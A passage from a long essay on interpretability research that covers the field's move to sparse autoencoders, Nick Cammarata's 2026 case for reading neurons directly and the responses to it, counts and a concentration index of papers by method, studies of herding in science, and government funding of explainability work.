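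Gao compares fully understanding a model to using a debugger, which can show a programmer all at once that several assumptions are wrong. Testing a model from outside is more like adding print statements, since each experiment yields only a little information. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and researchers can't tell when a safety method will stop working unless they know why it works.

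Gao disputes the idea that ambitious work can't measure its progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his group trained new models to be readable and the earlier researchers studied an existing one. He adds that every existing technique scores zero by the strictest measures anyone has proposed. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve, though a sceptic could easily use the same fact to argue against him.

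One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a human can't hold all the detail of a large model. The commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, but still wanted such work to continue alongside other approaches. DeepMind's researchers had also called reverse-engineering one bet among several, and admitted they found it hard to tell whether too many people were pursuing it. The two sides disagree more about where the next researcher should go than about which projects should exist.

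Richard Ngo, a researcher who had followed AI safety for years, criticised DeepMind's programme more broadly. He argued that the most important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. DeepMind's team agreed that curiosity sometimes leads to such discoveries, but thought researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

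The 2026 essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against the compromise. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of effort, but under the pragmatic programme, researchers who do this have to compete with methods that don't involve studying the internals. The projects that survive are then those that outperform these methods, whether or not they produced any understanding. The essay urges researchers to choose either understanding or results.

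Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went further in a comment on DeepMind's post. He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems and thought its disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He asked the community to reflect on its "genius worship", with Chris Olah as his example, and on how one approach had stayed dominant for so long. The change of direction vindicated Hendrycks, who had argued for other priorities, but his early record shows that he already had doubts. His explanation for the approach's dominance is harder to check, because Olah's reputation could have drawn people to a weak method or he could have earned that reputation through his results.

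### Why the statements can't settle the question

DeepMind's account fits quite well with the idea that the team learned from evidence. The team listed several results, said that none was decisive alone and described what might lead it to return. Another researcher wrote that they had left mechanistic interpretability almost a year before the December 2025 post because they had a general sense, which they struggled to make concrete, that the ambitious programme wasn't working. That person apparently acted on private experience before a prominent team made the case, whereas people in a cascade follow others despite their own experience.

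Potts's junior researchers fit a cascade much better, as do the people who tell Garriga-Alonso to work on something else, but both groups appear only in other people's descriptions. The first-hand accounts are mostly by senior researchers who made their own choices and influenced other people's. Any herd would have consisted largely of their followers, who have written much less about why they joined. Hendrycks remarked that most people change direction quietly.

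Honest answers from the followers might not show who copied Anthropic either. Someone who did could truthfully say that the evidence had persuaded them, since Anthropic's choice was itself evidence. The leaders' accounts are also not fully independent, because the leaders read one another's drafts. Lindsey commented on both DeepMind's post and Gao's reply, and Nanda commented on Gao's.

DeepMind's researchers can say what they hoped SAEs would do, but they probably can't tell whether they would have spent 2024 on SAEs if Anthropic had published the same results and then moved on to something else.

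## Re-examining the founding evidence: the return to neurons in 2026

Researchers had turned from neurons to dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, had helped gather the evidence for this and co-wrote "Zoom In", the first Circuits article. In October 2026 he went back over the evidence and decided that he and his colleagues had misread it. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable as they are, so researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a second model to untangle it.

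### The car circuit

The 2020 article included a puzzling circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to neurons in the next layer that otherwise looked like dog detectors. Cammarata and Olah, who had found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car signal in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. They used this example to introduce superposition.

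Cammarata now says it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw. He knows of no other published example. He also says that nothing later in the network reads the combination back out.

Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, gives more detail in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata's team had AI agents trace gradients through the circuit and cut selected connections. The "dog" neurons turned out to respond to left-right symmetric things facing the camera, including cars seen from the front. InceptionV1's training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, so a program searching for the image that most activates such a neuron tends to draw dogs.

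Cammarata also thinks the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, and round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had not found a property that cat faces and car fronts share. They also listed cat legs among the things that activate the neuron, which a V shape explains less obviously.

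The network was public, and researchers already knew how to cut connections and observe the effect, so someone could have tested the car circuit years earlier. But the field also had other evidence for superposition. It occurred in the toy networks of 2022, and researchers had found polysemantic neurons in language models. Cammarata's correction removes a famous example of superposition, but the theory has to be tested separately.

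### Messy late layers

InceptionV1's last layer had discouraged the early researchers even more, because they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with more modern components, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy. He had better tools in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

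He also trained the improved network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had neurons for many specific cars. Superposition suggests that a network short of neurons should instead use the same neuron for unrelated things.

In a more extreme test that Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One neuron for curves and rings did the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles.

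This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because that layer detects simple shapes that appear in almost every photograph. In the toy networks, superposition appeared only when features were rare. The toy task also required the network to recover every feature separately, so merging related features brought no benefit. An image classifier can often use a merged feature, such as one that detects curves of any kind. The tests across network sizes are more relevant, because they include late layers with rarer and more specific concepts.

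### Poles and recursive generalisation

For language models, Cammarata counts poles rather than whole neurons. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the layer's input $x$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are learned lists of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. If $g \cdot x$ is 2 and $u \cdot x$ is 3, the activation is about 5.3, and if $u \cdot x$ is −3, it is about −5.3. If $g \cdot x$ is −4, the gate is nearly shut and the activation stays close to zero. A neuron can therefore have a strong positive or negative activation, and each of these directions is called a pole. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the model's running state, so its two poles push that state in opposite directions.

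From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to detect something close to what it already detects, then something close to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find the combination arbitrary.

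A chain of small steps can connect almost anything, so an observer who already knows where the chain ends can easily invent the steps. In another of his examples, a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. As a stricter test, researchers could predict a neuron's next offshoots from an early stage of training, then check them later. They could also ask people to find paths between randomly chosen things and see how often they succeed.

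### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a one-layer language model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron got zero, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. In the OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and each explanation was scored on how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The 2026 audit measured how many jobs each pole has. A neuron can have one recognisable job and still be hard to predict word by word. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the audit's figure, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two clean poles. If the two poles were independent, a 90% rate per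 pole would mean that about 81% of neurons were clean at both.

The results also depend on the threshold for weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include sea voyages in general and other steam-age technology. The auditor has to decide whether those count as the same job. When he examined smaller samples more closely and looked only at strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any single score as precise.

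The tools used to study neurons also explain part of why they seemed to have unrelated functions. The tool used on the Titanic neuron looked only at the preceding text, so it didn't show that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a similar neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", but an automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

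The models also changed, and the experiments on InceptionV1 suggest that architecture alone can make a large difference. These figures aren't enough to work out how much each of the three factors contributes to the gap. That would require scoring Qwen3-32B with the 2023 method and auditing GPT-2 XL with the 2026 one. Much of the gap is probably due to definitions, since the two percentages measure different things.

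### What the companion paper measured

Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis. On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, followed it with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports experiments on another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

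In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons between them. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2, for example, that rise would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Even a small rise in loss can represent a substantial drop in ability, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4 dictionary in 2024.

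They then traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison was with random text, though, which makes the task easier, and deliberately difficult texts like those in AxBench would be a better test. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that perfect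 predictions would have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests involve much more than looking at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. They show that the descriptions capture something about how neurons behave, at least when activations are strong. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its activations, where the descriptions were also most precise.

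### Fewer neurons in proportion, more in total

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted on 28 November, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity result holds in other models. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

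| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model uses 286,000 neurons on a single token. Reading their descriptions at one per second would take about 79 hours. Explaining one behaviour may require far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and accurate.

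The fixed percentage may exaggerate the increase because larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute rise. The title also claims more than the experiment can show, because the group counted the neurons that matter but didn't check whether each one is readable. Even a network with hundreds of thousands of readable neurons could be too big for anyone to understand.

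Two of their other findings concern Goodfire's result more directly. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because the model uses it on every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of its active neurons.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly recipes, a neuron in that expert could seem to respond only to onions because the researcher never tests it on other text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Researchers still disagree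 about what routers do. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), some studies connect routing with token identity and the geometry of the model's internal states, which casts doubt on the idea that experts specialise in subjects.

### Where superposition might remain

Each layer of a transformer has a part called the MLP, which contains its neurons. The neurons all write to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that something like superposition happens in this stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components and found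 fewer active components than there are neurons.

Her remaining reason is that the stream has to compress much more. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, so about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles, however clean each neuron is.

If Linsefors is right, Cammarata and the supporters of dictionaries could both be partly correct. Dictionaries would still have a purpose on the residual stream, where Anthropic trained the SAEs behind Golden Gate Claude, but might not on a layer of neurons, where Anthropic's 2023 paper applied them. However, Linsefors thinks superposition isn't a very useful concept in practice.

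Compression in the stream would still make circuits harder to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that when many components communicate through a narrow channel, some will appear strongly connected even though the connection does nothing useful. So even someone who had correctly labeled every neuron could not read the algorithm directly from the weights. In August 2026 these Anthropic researchers still described neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on the context.

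Three months later, Shone and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, tested a similar idea by looking at what neurons add to the output. A neuron may have several roles at different times, but it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Doubts about directions in general also apply to neurons. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt, who had helped devise control tasks for probes, trained a single steering vector that made a model do a different task at each of four strengths. He concludes that researchers shouldn't assume a direction stands for one concept. His result is a problem mainly for SAEs and steering vectors. But a neuron also adds a fixed vector at varying strengths, so researchers should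 check whether its effect keeps the same meaning as the strength changes.

### The critics and Goodfire's interests

MIT Technology Review covered the dispute on 19 October (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Chris Potts, who had also criticised the rush to SAEs, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

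Potts spoke three weeks before the companion paper appeared, and that paper answers part of his complaint. Hilton's objection holds up better. His percentage is a rough judgement, but it is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what a part mainly does falls far short of knowing how the parts together produce an answer. Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

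In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings hold beyond the prompts Goodfire studied, pointing out that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text could miss a mode that appears once in a billion tokens. Weak activations that barely affect the average loss could also matter in a rare case.

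Goodfire has money at stake, because an interpretability company gains if customers and potential acquirers believe that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had also invested in the method that Cammarata now questions. Its *understanding and steering llama 3* describes how the company trained its own SAE and used it to steer a model. The company has not committed itself only to neurons, either. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will win, and expects different ones to suit neurons, attention and the residual stream.

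### Correction or another wave?

Some of the early reaction looked like the start of herding. Within about a day of publication, a well-known OpenAI researcher called the essay an important moment in the history of science, although the main evidence about language models at that point was a preliminary audit. Cammarata was also an unusually persuasive critic of "Zoom In" because of his history with it.

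But outsiders tested the claims much sooner than they had with SAEs. The comparison across 23 models appeared about six weeks after the essay, whereas SAEs weren't broadly compared with simpler methods for more than a year. Researchers had also kept working on neurons throughout the SAE years, and Tigges and colleagues cite such studies from 2021 onwards. Kitcher's model implies that a small group should keep an unpopular method going, and because one did, the return to neurons didn't depend on one essay.

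Researchers have also begun testing neurons against simple alternatives. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than trained classifiers. But steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons need no dictionary or labels, so matching a trained method would still be a useful result.

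inneratom-ai plan a labelling study to test the 90% figure. The most informative version would fix the threshold for weak activations in advance and hide from the raters whether they were seeing neurons, SAE latents or random directions. It would also include a network with random weights, since SAE latents from such networks had scored almost as well as those from trained ones. If neurons clearly beat the random controls, researchers would have a good reason to return to them. If they don't, and newcomers keep choosing neurons anyway, that would be much better evidence of herding than the excitement of October 2026.

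## Counts and surveys: how concentrated the field has been

Finding out whether newcomers are crowding onto neurons, or how many crowded onto sparse autoencoders (SAEs) earlier, requires a count. There seems to be no published count of interpretability papers by method for all of 2018 to 2026, and the figures people quote are mostly impressions. In early 2025 a self-described outsider wrote on a forum that half of mechanistic interpretability was SAEs, without giving a source. *Sparse Autoencoders*, the abstract of a workshop talk (Nanda, 2024), called them "a big focus" of recent work. Both impressions may be roughly right.

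### What the existing counts show

Keyword searches don't work well for counting interpretability papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. They explain that such searches miss papers that never use the term, as well as everything on blogs and forums. In a medical database, the same phrase mostly returns papers about biological mechanisms.

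The best available count is much larger. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected 617 papers on explaining or interpreting models from six recent machine learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. These are the shares of papers mainly about each kind of method:

| Conference | Concept-based, including SAEs | Mechanistic | Saliency and other feature attribution |
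| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2023 | 34% | 8% | 24% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 32% | 18% | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 28% | 20% | 15% |
| ICML 2024 | 26% | 17% | 25% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 33% | 23% | 11% |
| ICLR 2025 | 34% | 30% | 15% |

Concept-based methods already made up about a third of the total at the two 2023 conferences, and researchers submitted those papers before the SAE papers of that autumn came out. The share then stayed about the same, so the first column does not show a rush to SAEs. SAEs may have replaced older concept-based methods within the category, but the count doesn't separate the two.

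The mechanistic share rose at all three conferences from one year to the next. Saliency maps and related feature attribution methods never disappeared, although Adebayo's group had published its randomisation tests in 2018, and they remain more common in research on images. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from two specialised conferences in 2025. They found that 23% of the relevant computer vision papers were about feature attribution and 8% were about mechanistic work, compared with 9% and 27% in computational linguistics. Researchers' choice of method evidently depends partly on which networks they study.

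These figures are rough. The categories overlap, since many SAE papers also count as mechanistic. The team checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the true rate of agreement is plausibly between 70% and 96%. The 8% for ICML 2023 appears to be three papers.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 SAE studies: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. So there is no sign that people stopped publishing on SAEs after Google DeepMind's team gave them a lower priority in March 2025. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a growth curve. They date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts as 2025. They also selected the studies for a review, and a sample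 of only SAE papers can't show what share of the field they were.

### A concentration index

Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of an annual survey of AI safety research, comes closest to listing each research agenda's share of the field. It sorts 2025 papers into 14 agendas. Sparse coding, which covers SAEs, has the most papers with 44, followed by reverse engineering with 33. The other twelve have between 3 and 19 each, and the total is 202 if no paper appears twice.

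Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The same index works for methods:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of papers that use method $i$. If every paper uses the same method, $H$ is 1. If the papers are split equally among $k$ methods, it is $1/k$. So $1/H$ can be read as the number of equally popular methods that would give the same concentration. $H$ is also the chance that two papers drawn at random (allowing the same one twice) use the same method.

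Sparse coding's share is 44/202, or 0.218, and its square is 0.047. Reverse engineering adds 0.027 and the other twelve agendas add 0.038 between them, so

$$H \approx 0.047 + 0.027 + 0.038 = 0.112, \qquad 1/H \approx 8.9$$

Papers are as concentrated across the 14 agendas as they would be across about nine equally popular ones. If sparse coding had half of the papers and the other 13 agendas shared the rest equally, the sum of the squared shares, $H$, would be 0.27, equivalent to fewer than four equally popular agendas.

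This suggests that interpretability for AI safety was fairly diverse in 2025, but the result depends a lot on how the agendas are divided. Much reverse engineering now uses transcoders, which are also sparse dictionaries. Merging the reverse-engineering and sparse-dictionary agendas raises $H$ to 0.18, equivalent to about five and a half equally sized agendas. The list also covers only one year, and if there was a peak in SAE work, it probably came earlier. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* notes that its compilers aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

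Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on SAE research in 2025. In April 2024, Anthropic's team guessed that all of mechanistic interpretability had about 50 full-time positions. The two estimates may rest on different definitions of a position, but SAE research probably employed about as many people in 2025 as the whole field had a year or so before.

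### A count someone could make

A better count would not be difficult or expensive. It could use a random sample of 200 papers from each year between 2018 and 2026, including conference papers, workshop papers, laboratory reports and forum posts. Some lists to sample from already exist. Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers on explainable AI for *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, and these could supply the earlier years. BlackboxNLP, the workshop on interpretability in language processing, posts abstracts on its *Accepted Papers* page, which listed 28 full papers in one recent year.

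The people coding the papers should record which method produced each paper's main result, regardless of its label, because "mechanistic" often describes the authors' community, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out. Coders should also read beyond the abstract. According to *When AI Meets Science* (2026), the share of academic works reporting any method has grown to around 50%, from as little as 5% in the social sciences and humanities in 1960, and part of the rise comes from better and more standardised abstracts. A method could therefore seem to spread only because more abstracts mention it.

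Two people should code each paper separately, using the same categories for every year, and note whether it compares its method with a simpler one. If 1,800 papers are too many to read, they can label some by hand and train a classifier on those. Library science researchers did this for 26,965 articles from 21 journals in *Usage frequency and application variety of research methods* (2026), starting from 1,977 that people had already labelled.

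Each year's sample should be the same size because small samples exaggerate concentration. If someone drew 28 papers at random from the 2025 mix, $H$ would average about 0.14 instead of 0.11. A small workshop in 2018 would therefore look more concentrated than a large one in 2026 even if the mix had not changed.

### What people say about their choices

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and asked why they had chosen those methods. Respondents could give several reasons. The most common was ease of use or good documentation, which 53% gave, while 47% said the method was popular and only 29% said it was backed by rigorous research and testing.

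This is the most direct evidence that people in the field follow one another, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit it. But popularity can be a sensible reason to choose a method, because more users will find its faults and colleagues can interpret its results more easily. The survey was also small and mostly about older methods. Of the respondents, 71% had used feature attribution and 12% had used mechanistic interpretability. They named 16 techniques within feature attribution, so popularity had not led them all to the same one.

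Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and 44% said they didn't know how to check. Without such checks, people learn little from their own experience and have little besides other people's choices to guide them.

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied a larger community. Their dataset of 185,384 papers consisted of every paper from the two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that cited them or that they cited. Interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout. Most of their citations came from outside the track. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of being cited more than a random paper on machine translation.

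These results are evidence against the idea that interpretability researchers only cite each other. But they don't show how readers used the work, since the most influential interpretability papers were most often cited for background. Of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, when enthusiasm for SAEs was high. More than a third of the papers that respondents named as influences analysed a model's representations, and 24% involved probing, so older methods still shaped people's work in this community, at least. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for progress in language processing than other respondents did. This is at most weak evidence that they hadn't joined the field just because others had, since people can doubt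 a field's usefulness and still follow its fashions.

Neither part of the study counts SAE papers, and both miss a lot of relevant work. Mosbach and colleagues left out the general machine learning conferences, BlackboxNLP, the forums and Anthropic's website, which is where most of the excitement about SAEs was.

### Concentration in AI and in science generally

Studies of other fields have much more data. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers per year, its most cited papers receive a larger share of the citations and stay at the top for longer. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

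Chu and Evans suggest that people who can't keep up with the number of papers being published fall back on the ones everybody knows. This would be a kind of herding, but the old papers may also simply be better. Interpretability, with a few hundred papers a year at the main conferences, is too small for the effect to be strong, though machine learning as a whole is large enough.

In a 2020 study of preprints, Joel Klinger and colleagues reported that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing in the preceding years. Work involving companies was less diverse and more influential than purely academic work, and it tended to focus on deep learning. Deep learning had produced large improvements by then, so much of the narrowing was probably justified.

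Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers working on the same machine learning task increasingly tested their models on the same few datasets. Datasets from just 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they recorded. Sharing datasets has the benefit of making methods easier to compare.

All three studies measure how concentrated research is, but not whether it is right. Valentin Danchev and colleagues measured both in 2019. They compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of automated experiments that had tested many such effects at once. Among claims addressed by more than one finding, those from centralised communities, where the same authors kept appearing and used similar methods, were less likely to replicate. Agreement among several papers is therefore weaker evidence when the same people wrote them using the same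 tools. This applies to the negative results on SAEs as much as to the positive ones, since many of them relied on the same collection of SAEs.

The study compared existing communities, so something else about the centralised ones could explain their worse record. Interpretability also has no equivalent of the automated experiments.

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues came closest to isolating the influence of leading scientists in a 2019 study of the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. A scientist's death rarely has anything to do with new evidence about a theory, so if the field then changes relative to similar fields whose leading scientists lived, the scientist's absence is probably the cause. Former collaborators of the scientists who died published less in the field, while everyone else published about 8% more. The additional papers were unusually likely to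 become highly cited, and many were by people who had not worked in the field before.

The researchers found little sign that stars had used control of grants or journals to keep these newcomers out. The newcomers may have stayed away earlier because they thought it unwise to challenge the star, or expected the star's circle to be unreceptive. However, an 8% increase is modest, and it isn't evidence that most people in these fields were working on the wrong thing.

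Interpretability has no comparable experiment. A prominent team at DeepMind moved away from SAEs because of evidence that everyone else could also read, so any later change in other people's work could be due to the team's departure or to the evidence.

### Do AI tools narrow research further?

AI could make scientists' choices more alike if it works best on problems that already have a lot of data. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao and colleagues compared natural scientists who used AI in their research with those who didn't. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered an almost 5% smaller range of topics.

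The individual benefits are much larger than the collective narrowing, which helps explain why scientists would adopt the tools anyway. Banerjee's restaurant example involves the same conflict. But Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused these differences, since ambitious scientists, for example, may be quicker to adopt it. Their data includes older machine learning as well as language models, so the result doesn't show how today's research agents affect the choice of topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) says AI makes it easier to search near what is already known but may discourage more distant searches, and considers the net effect on creativity an open question.

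### The dates that would help

A high $H$ could result from herding or from deserved popularity, and to tell which, we would also need to know when each group started using the method. Publication dates are too late for this, often by a year. The date of a preprint's first version is better, and the dates of grant applications, fellowship proposals or the first entries in a code repository would be better still.

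With projects' starting dates, someone could compare the share of new projects using SAEs in three periods: before January 2025, when the first broad comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods appeared; the two months before DeepMind's announcement; and the months after it. If the share was already falling in those two months, people were responding to the published results. If it fell only after the announcement, they were waiting for DeepMind, though perhaps for its new experiments rather than its reputation. Two months is short, so only a large sample could show the difference.

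One could also get a sense of how carefully groups adopted SAEs by checking whether each group's first SAE project in 2024 compared SAEs with a simple alternative before extending them. All the published counts miss abandoned projects. Workshops could help fill this gap by releasing anonymous figures on the methods used in rejected and withdrawn submissions.

Most of this information about 2024 is probably lost, but researchers began returning to neurons only about two months ago, so someone could still survey them. The survey could ask people starting neuron projects now which results they have read, what their own first experiments showed and how many of their colleagues are doing the same, then ask again after the first large labelling study comes out.

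## Funding, jobs and training: which approaches can survive

In Kitcher's model, a field does best when some of its researchers work on the second-best method. Those researchers need a salary until the method produces results, and newcomers also need a supervisor who knows it. Funders publish what they are looking for and roughly how much they will spend, but seldom which proposals they rejected. Their documents are therefore better evidence of which approaches they invited than of which ones survived because of their funding.

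### Governments

The first large programme aimed to give users explanations. It began with *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the website of XAITK, a software toolkit connected with the programme. Teams built explainable models and interfaces, studied the psychology of explanation, and tested the results on data analysis and autonomous systems. Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, reported that one team, led by Charles River Analytics, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million.

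DARPA paid for a result and left much of the choice of method to the teams. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha say the goal required, among other things, learning more explainable models, so teams could build interpretable systems from scratch or explain existing ones.

The US National Science Foundation has paid for equipment instead. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes a $9 million grant for a computing service that lets outside researchers study large models. David Bau, who worked on Network Dissection, leads the project. The foundation releases the money in stages and had committed $6.2 million by late 2025, up from $1.6 million, according to records collected by HigherGov. A service like this lowers the critical mass a method needs, because a small group can work on a large model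 without buying the hardware to run it.

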